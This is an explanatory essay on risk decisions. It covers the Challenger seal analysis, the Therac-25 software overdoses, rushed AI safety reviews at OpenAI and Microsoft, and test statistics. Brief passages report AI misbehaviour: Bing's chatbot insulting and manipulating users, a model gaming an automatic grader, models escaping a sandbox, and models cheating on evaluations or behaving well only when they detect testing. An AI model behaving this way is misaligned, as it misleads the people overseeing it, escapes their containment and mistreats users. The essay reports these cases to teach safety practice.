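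If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with distress would be about 1 in 250. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, and only 35 of them consist entirely of flights with distress. The 1 in 250 figure overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from looking at the same data.

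The leak test was another possible cause of the distress. Before launch, technicians checked the joints for leaks with pressurised air, and early in 1984 they raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the protective putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did 11 warmer ones, of which only two had distress. Even among the flights tested at the higher pressure, the chance that all four cold ones would have distress by coincidence is only about 1 in 90.

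Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley carried out a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability *p* of distress changes with temperature *t* by fitting the equation log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt* to the record. A negative *b* means that distress becomes more likely in the cold, and they found strong evidence of this. Most damaged rings had still sealed, so they also estimated the probability that a joint would fail catastrophically. They estimated that it was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and that waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

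The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extends the trend to a temperature 22 degrees below that of the coldest previous flight. That uncertainty was a reason to wait, and the delay could have been short. In a first call at 5:45 pm, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day.

In *Challenger*, a teaching note that reprints part of the 1989 paper, Cherry asks what would have happened if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two. The incomplete chart might then have shown more damage at lower temperatures, and the managers might have reached the correct answer by luck. They may have seen even less data that evening than the chart contained. A temperature table from Boisjoly's presentation, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, lists only two past flights, at 53°F and 75°F, along with four ground-test motors.

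Statistical analysis would also have met resistance at NASA. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". But adding the missing flights didn't require logistic regression. The engineers had noticed the right danger, and that comparison would have made it hard to dismiss.

### How damage became normal

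By January 1986, NASA and Thiokol had accepted damage to the seals for more than four years. The design allowed for no damage, because neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the seals. The first warning came in a 1977 pressure test, before any shuttle flew, when the joint opened although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems.

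On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later NASA stopped classifying the secondary ring as a dependable backup, so the joint no longer met one of the agency's own rules. NASA waived that rule in March 1983, and many of its managers kept assuming that the backup would usually work.

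O-ring erosion returned in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on this basis, with a margin of about 5%, although the design had originally permitted no erosion. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

After the 53°F flight in January 1985, Thiokol described the condition as "not desirable but is acceptable". In April an O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, and this one never did. The safety margin therefore measured only how much rubber a working seal could lose, but the engineers feared that in the cold a ring might not seal at all.

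In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a launch constraint because of the nozzle damage, which meant NASA should not fly until someone had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, an entry marked the problem closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

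This is normalisation of deviance, and it did not require carelessness. Unlike the attendants in the delivery-robot example, who stopped writing down the rolls, Thiokol's engineers measured erosion to a thousandth of an inch, tested damaged rings and gave reasons for each decision to fly. But they judged each flight's damage against the damage on earlier flights, so only something worse than before stood out. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, since surviving one round made the next seem safer. Aldrich later found that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, which kept it out of the reports meant to alert him.

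### Culture or schedule pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of Challenger made normalisation of deviance widely known, disagreed with Feynman's comparison. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she denies that the launch was calculated wrongdoing or that anyone was playing Russian roulette, a game whose players know there is a bullet in the gun. In her view, the managers followed their organisation's rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, because the organisation's idea of acceptable risk had drifted over the years.

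The Commission put more weight on pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy acknowledged he may have said that a 53°F limit might keep NASA from launching until April, but he denied directing Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

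A phone call that night strongly supports Vaughan's view. At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich to warn that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the seals. A manager hiding bad news to protect the date would hardly volunteer a different reason for delay, though the omission looks terrible in hindsight. The launch rules covered weather in the recovery area but set no limit for the temperature of the joints. Mulloy considered the seal question resolved at his own level and reported what the rules required.

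Other evidence fits Vaughan's reading less well. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly says that after the 53°F flight NASA's managers insisted on softening his warning about the cold before it went to higher review boards. The official record is consistent with this, though it doesn't establish a motive. By the top-level review, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature had become a single chart that did not mention it. Lund's testimony also fits her reading poorly, because if engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, the managers broke with their own culture that night.

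Her explanation therefore works better for the years before the launch than for the last few hours. Drift explains why intelligent people thought damaged seals were tolerable, but not why Lund, with no new data on the cold, gave up a recommendation he had made two hours earlier. The customer's displeasure explains his reversal, but it probably would not have been enough if Thiokol and NASA had not already grown used to erosion. A project lead should worry about both drift and pressure from a customer, particularly since most of the drift can happen while no deadline is near.

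### Judging a manager by how things turned out

The earlier flights strongly hint at how people would have judged the decision to launch Challenger if the seals had held, but the accident itself cannot show this. An experiment can keep the decision the same and change only the outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked participants to rate the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same choices in every version of the story, but the mission ended in success, failure or a near miss. Ratings based only on those choices should have been the same for all three outcomes, but participants tended to treat the near miss as a success.

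A manager who gets credit for a lucky escape has little reason to investigate it. In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to make riskier choices afterwards. The researchers distinguish calculated risk from felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems. They think a near miss makes people feel safer even when the calculated risk doesn't justify it.

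Feeling safer after a success can be rational. Suppose a project lead thinks her prototype is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Suppose also that a sound prototype fails in 1% of demonstrations and has a near miss in 2%, while a faulty one fails in 20% and has a near miss in 30%. If she learns only that the last demonstration did not fail, the probability that the prototype is faulty drops from 50% to about 45%. If she learns that it was a near miss, the probability rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. Recording the near miss only as a success would therefore lower her estimate slightly when it should rise sharply.

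Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied cases including hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm, and found that some near misses prompt people to act rather than making them complacent. Both reactions occurred in the shuttle program. The badly eroded nozzle seal frightened Mulloy into imposing a launch constraint, and successful flights then made the constraint easier to waive.

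The experiments are good evidence that a lucky outcome can improve people's opinion of a decision, but they don't show how large the effect would be on a project lead's own team, or that it caused the Challenger launch. Participants judged a stranger from a short written story, with no colleagues to argue with and no career at stake. A real lead has test logs, which might correct the bias, but her reputation also depends on calling the demonstration a success, which might strengthen it.

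A lead whose last risky demonstration went well has reason to distrust the team's relief. Tinsley writes that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of poor leadership and sometimes because of more basic psychology. One simple precaution is to give the logs to an engineer who was not at the demonstration, without revealing how it ended, and ask whether they would have let it go ahead.

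## The Therac-25 radiation machine and behaviour nobody could explain, 1985–87

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Hospitals that used it had much less to go on than Thiokol's engineers, who knew which part of the booster worried them even though they could not prove it would fail. For much of that time the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had little information from inside AECL, so their account is clearer about what the company told hospitals than about what its managers knew.

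The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current because a filter absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-rays, and moved magnets into place to spread the beam for electron treatment. The main danger was that the machine would fire a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware circuits to guard against this. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without giving a reason.

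### Three injuries in 1985

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a red-hot sensation during electron treatment near her collarbone. She told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. A typical dose was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. He asked AECL, the machine's manufacturer, whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers said it could not. The printout feature was off, so the hospital had no paper record. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL did not investigate. It later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the accident before March 1986, although the physicist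 had asked "some rather odd questions".

Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "H-tilt" and "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", as operators routinely did. The machine stopped again with the same message, and the operator pressed P three more times before it locked. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer in November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement had she lived. These machines stopped often, which helps explain why the operator kept pressing P. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

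AECL sent an engineer to Hamilton but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected that one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position had briefly failed. Its engineers wired in the error signals that such a failure would produce and found weaknesses, including that a single wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position. They changed the design to tolerate one failed switch and added a software check on the turntable's movement. In September, AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold.

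The engineers had shown that a faulty switch could cause trouble, but not that a switch had failed in Hamilton. AECL admitted to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause, which is incompatible with its claim of a 100,000-fold improvement. If the company had been 90% sure that the switch was to blame, even a perfect repair would have reduced the expected risk only tenfold, because there was a 10% chance that the real fault remained. To justify its claim, AECL would have had to be 99.999% sure.

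A consultant to the Hamilton clinic and Canada's radiation regulator wanted protection that did not depend on AECL's guess. Both called for a sensor to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, and the regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to lock the machine. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three, and did not announce the sensor until after the sixth overdose.

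In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped redness on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that shaped the beam, but the hospital had already thrown them away. They ruled out chemotherapy because it should have affected other treated areas too. They X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. When they asked AECL, it sent two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded "cause unknown". The hospital's physicist later explained that after a 100,000-fold improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

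### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was entering a prescription to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-rays by habit, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", and pressed return several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. The display read "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and showed that it had delivered 6 of 202 units. She pressed P to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. Simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, against the 180 prescribed.

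AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, asked whether there had been other overdoses. By his account, AECL's staff said they knew of none. Yet the company had investigated the Hamilton accident and answered the letter from Yakima, and it had learned of the Marietta lawsuit by that month. The engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but an independent firm found no electrical fault. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April.

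Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the man died three weeks later. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated the sequence until the message came back, and found that the error depended on how fast they edited the prescription. Hager needed practice to type quickly enough. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, and Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

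The software ran several tasks in turn. After the operator entered a treatment type and energy, one task set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It checked for changes to the prescription only while it set the first magnet. A separate task moved the turntable, using the corrected entry. So if the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the beam stayed set for X-rays while the turntable moved to the position for electrons. The software never checked that the beam setting matched the turntable position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the dose reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors.

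Only fast typing could trigger this fault, so the Tyler machine became more dangerous as its operator got faster with practice. It had treated more than 500 patients in two years. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) uses the Therac-25 to show that a failure rate can change over time, so a long record of safe use may come from conditions that no longer hold.

AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger, and ordered a fuller repair plan. The plan was still under review on 17 January 1987, when the Yakima machine gave a second patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

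This accident had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a certain counter was not zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th step and the software skipped the check. The operator had pressed "set" at one of those moments. AECL could not reproduce this fault either, and found it only by examining the software. If each press had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the fault, 100 attempts would miss it about 68% of the time, and a tester would need 766 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Failing to reproduce a fault is therefore reassuring only if the tests were likely to reveal it. Slow typing at Tyler was very unlikely to do so, even with many repetitions.

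Ed Miller of the FDA thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident as well. Leveson and Turner also suspect a software error there, but say nobody can now determine which one was responsible. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The suspension lasted until August.

Only 11 of these machines existed, so comparing the reports should have been easy. But US law required manufacturers, not hospitals, to report injuries to the FDA, and AECL had no procedure for following up suspected accidents. Users heard about problems mostly from each other. It is unclear whether AECL's staff concealed the earlier cases from Hager or had never connected them. Either would have left a hospital without information it needed to decide whether to switch its machine back on.

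### What belongs in an anomaly record

The Therac-25 cases suggest what someone should write down when a system does something unexpected:

| What to record | What happened with the Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs, with their order and speed | Hager could reproduce Malfunction 54 because the operator remembered her keystrokes |
| Version and settings | Different clinics measured very different doses when they simulated the same fault |
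| Time, and what the team kept as evidence | Yakima threw away the trays before anyone recognised the injury |
| Who saw it, in their own words | Patients described heat and burning while the display showed little or no dose |
| Attempts to reproduce it, including failures | AECL's first tests at Tyler did not repeat the fast editing |
| Rival explanations | AECL settled on the switch after Hamilton |
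| What would tell them apart | Yakima compared the heating pad's wires with the stripes |

A hurried team is most likely to leave out the last entry. At Hamilton, a log of the switch signals alongside an independent measurement of the turntable's position could have let investigators tell a faulty switch from faulty software. Users later asked for a printed log of this kind, but AECL said the computer did not have enough memory.

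Records of faults in AI systems need more detail, because the same input can give different results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that made its Claude models choose wrong words. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending partly on how many requests the server was handling together and whether debugging tools were on. The record should therefore include the server's configuration as well as the model and prompt. It should also identify the exact build of the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault, reported by customers in 2026, that staff had trouble reproducing, partly because two unrelated internal changes hid it. Specific examples from users helped the company find it.

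Rival explanations are harder to separate when a model has learned the behaviour. In OpenAI's example, a model learns that an automatic grader prefers one style of code, then starts writing in that style. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may assume that the user has the same preference, or training may just have made the style more prominent. OpenAI's test gives the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, so that the model has to choose between them.

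### Whether an unexplained anomaly must block a live test

On a strict view, a team should not launch until it knows the cause of unexplained behaviour, because otherwise it cannot tell how bad the next occurrence will be. The stoppages at Hamilton looked like dozens of earlier harmless ones. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, also argues against accepting a software flaw on the grounds that it is supposedly rare. Engineers who knew enough about the flaw to estimate the odds properly could fix it instead.

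A more permissive answer is that a team may go ahead if it can limit the consequences, whatever the cause. The Therac-20 is good evidence for this. It had the same editing fault, but its hardware circuits kept the beam off, so the fault only blew fuses. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compares formal models of the two machines and finds the Therac-20 strictly more robust. Miller took a similar position after the FDA finished its review. He could not say that every software error was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

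This answer is attractive for learned systems, since no programmer wrote the behaviour and there may be no single faulty line of code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. Staff noticed the habit in November 2025 and took months to trace it to a training reward that favoured such words in one optional "Nerdy" personality. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in its coding product. It would have been unreasonable to hold back a model for months over such a minor problem.

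A supporter of the strict rule could reply that OpenAI did find the cause once it looked hard enough, and that the cause was more worrying than the symptom. A reward meant for one personality had changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, and next time the habit might not be funny. A similar argument applies to the fuses. They had been blowing on the University of Chicago's Therac-20 for as long as the university had owned it, usually when new students were learning to use it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced them to the editing fault only after the deaths in Tyler. An earlier investigation might have revealed the Therac-25's fault on a machine where it could not hurt anyone.

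The strict rule also has a weakness, because a team under pressure can satisfy it by naming a cause. AECL named a cause and made a repair after Hamilton. Even a correct explanation may be incomplete. In August 2025, Anthropic removed an old workaround because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic later reversed the change on one model even though it had never reproduced the fault there, which was sensible because undoing a change doesn't require an explanation.

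Blocking a system can also harm the people who depend on it. The Therac-25 treated cancer, and even in February 1987 the FDA allowed its use for individual patients whose need outweighed the risk. That exception is much harder to justify for a prototype that nobody relies on yet.

The permissive answer seems right in principle, but few of the limits teams propose would meet its terms. A limit should hold under every explanation the team has not ruled out, it should not depend on the part under suspicion, and someone has to test it. The intercom and video monitor at Tyler were supposed to let the operator notice a patient in trouble, and neither was working. The Therac-25's dose display failed because of the overdose itself. For an AI agent the usual limit is a sandbox, and OpenAI's models got out of one in July 2026 after earlier warning signs. If the lead has no limit that meets these conditions,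 the anomaly should block the test, even if it has happened only once and the engineers have tried for a week to reproduce it without success.

For the delivery robot that sometimes rolls forward, a speed limiter built into the motors could be enough, provided the team had tested it with the navigation software sending wrong commands. A speed cap inside the navigation software would not be enough, because whatever makes the robot roll might also override the cap.

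## Safety reviews skipped or shortened before launches, 2022–2025

Between 2022 and 2025, employees and outside testers accused OpenAI, or its partner Microsoft, of skipping or rushing safety reviews before exposing the public to three new AI systems. None of these episodes led to an inquiry like the one into the Challenger disaster. The evidence comes mostly from journalists, who often relied on anonymous sources, and from the companies' replies.

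### Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment in another product.

In a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo alleged that Microsoft had run a small live trial of an early, then-unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Bing's users allegedly did not know about the trial, and the board had reportedly not reviewed it. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the board learned of the trial from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman,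 replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

The allegation looked weak at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it, though confidentiality agreements might have kept him from saying more. Microsoft's denial was wrong, and it later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation. The confirmation settles which model Microsoft used, but the claim that it went ahead without the board's approval still rests on Kokotajlo and the New Yorker.

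The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from lower down in OpenAI, or if its leaders assumed that Microsoft had followed the advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

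At least one user in India, Deepa Gupta, had complained about the Sydney chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. He wrote on 23 November 2022 that it "became rude" when he compared it to a robot named Sofia. He also wrote that when he threatened to report it, it told him nobody would listen and called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled ones that other users received later. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post in February 2023, said the Microsoft representative on the forum had no idea what was going on.

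Gupta's complaint doesn't prove that GPT-4 misbehaved, because it is unclear which model generated the insults. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that was built on earlier models and entered testing in India in late 2020. Gupta had no way of knowing which model he was talking to, and the representative apparently didn't know either, so neither could have identified the model, the most basic entry in an anomaly record.

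Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023. OpenAI had warned it about the risks of releasing a chatbot built on the unfinished GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Within days, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, said very long conversations could confuse the model. The company then limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

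Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but Microsoft had already tested outside the lab, and a similar complaint had been on its forum for almost three months. If anyone responsible for the launch had read it, they could have asked for longer test conversations or introduced the five-turn limit before release.

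Microsoft could reasonably defend the Indian trial as the start of a staged rollout, and rude replies are a minor harm compared with a radiation burn. Microsoft might also have regarded the trial as an experiment rather than a release, and so outside the board's remit. But if the board's rules could be read that way, they were badly written, because a chatbot can insult someone as easily in an experiment as after a release.

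### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The previous summer, it had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It had since published its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply the framework.

According to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. Before this testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the model. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

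The invitation suggests that the organisers didn't expect a refusal, though it doesn't show that the tests were bad. Many employees who disliked the process also expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected to OpenAI treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. This could matter more with a later model whose result was in doubt.

OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". To prepare, his team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief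 technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback is the best part of this case, and other project leads could copy it. A tester who finds a serious problem two days before a launch knows that reporting it may delay the launch. If an earlier version is ready, the company can launch that version on time instead of the new model. But someone has to understand the test results in time to make the switch, and the preparedness team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse them.

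Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reported that staff had nine days, which is compatible with the Post's figure if the testers worked one full week and the weekends on either side. OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. This is important evidence in OpenAI's favor, but it doesn't contradict the Post, because the red teamers examined unfinished versions, while the preparedness team appears to have had about a week with the version intended for launch.

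Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, so his criticism supports the claim of a pattern but cannot be first-hand evidence about the GPT-4o tests. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o did cause problems, but not the kind that catastrophic-risk tests are designed to detect.

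OpenAI said it would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative recalled his team's reaction as "Let's not do it again".

### Days for o3

Eleven months after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report concerned o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one person who worked on those tests told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A current tester called the shorter period reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

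The complaints also concerned which tests OpenAI ran. To measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can first fine-tune it, or train it further on specialised material. This takes custom data, computing power and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI said that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task, but gave no such result for any newer model.

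A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions saved before a model is finished, and then releasing a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

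Comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with a few days in 2025 is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The Financial Times (2023) reported that developers were still changing GPT-4 while people tested it, and that Lauren Kahn and other security testers found its answers "considerably safer" by the end. Some of those months therefore went into fixing the model rather than testing it. By 2025 OpenAI could also reuse tests it had already built. The GPT-4 review was also less strict than its length suggests, since Microsoft had given an early version to Indian users before OpenAI finished the review.

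Automation addresses only part of the criticism. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight that once took people weeks. It helps much less with dangers nobody has thought to ask about, and a danger that takes two months to surface is probably one of these. A short test may be adequate when the testers already know what to look for, but a new model may have abilities they don't know to check.

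### Evaluators in 2026

Axios reported in July 2026 that evaluators were still short of time and by then also had trouble making tests hard enough. Many leading models scored highly on routine cybersecurity tests. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, called this "a crisis in benchmarking", because if every model gets 95%, the companies may have trained on the test.

An AI developer or other client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished security flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company told him that its model could look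 for flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would also turn a laboratory test into a live test on strangers' computers.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, added that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated. More testing time won't necessarily solve this, since a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can do so for six months. Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before release. This would relieve pressure in the last week, but it would mean relying more on tests of earlier checkpoints, so someone would still have to check the final version.

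### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing a dated list of the tests it planned for each model, showing which it completed and on which version. If it completed every planned test of GPT-4o, its representative was right that a week was enough time to carry out the plan. It could answer the objection about checkpoints by repeating a random sample of the tests on the released model and publishing any differences. The Deployment Safety Board's minutes and Microsoft's records of who received which model would probably be enough to settle the questions about the Indian trial.

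It is harder to tell whether the plans themselves were good enough. OpenAI could publish the date when testers first found each serious problem in GPT-4. If they found almost all of them in the first two weeks, the later months added little, but if they were still finding new ones in the fifth month, a one-week test of a comparable model would probably miss a lot. The tester's remark about two months favours the second possibility, but it is one person's recollection, and today's tools might find the same problems on the first day.

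To check this, OpenAI could give an early version of GPT-4 and current tools to testers who don't know the model's faults, then count how many of the known faults they find in a week. Heidecke's confidence would look justified if they found 18 out of 20, but not if they found nine.

A project lead can run a smaller check during the test by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably finds about half of all problems, and its 10 suggest a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about four. This estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy problems, but it is better than assuming that nothing remains.

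### What a clean test can show

If a system fails independently on each use with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* test runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test. The answer, called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time.

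A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures a day for a chatbot that people use a million times a day. The table also shows how likely a test of each size is to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
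| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

The third column gives the worst case that the test doesn't rule out, but the real number may be zero. 3,000 failures a day would be tolerable if they were clumsy sentences, but not if they were instructions for making a poison.

The delivery robot's acceptance criterion, no contact with the dummy in 1,000 runs, was less demanding than it looked. If the robot meets 200 pedestrians a day, a clean result is compatible with three collisions every five days. The robot may be safer than that, but the yard test alone can't show it.

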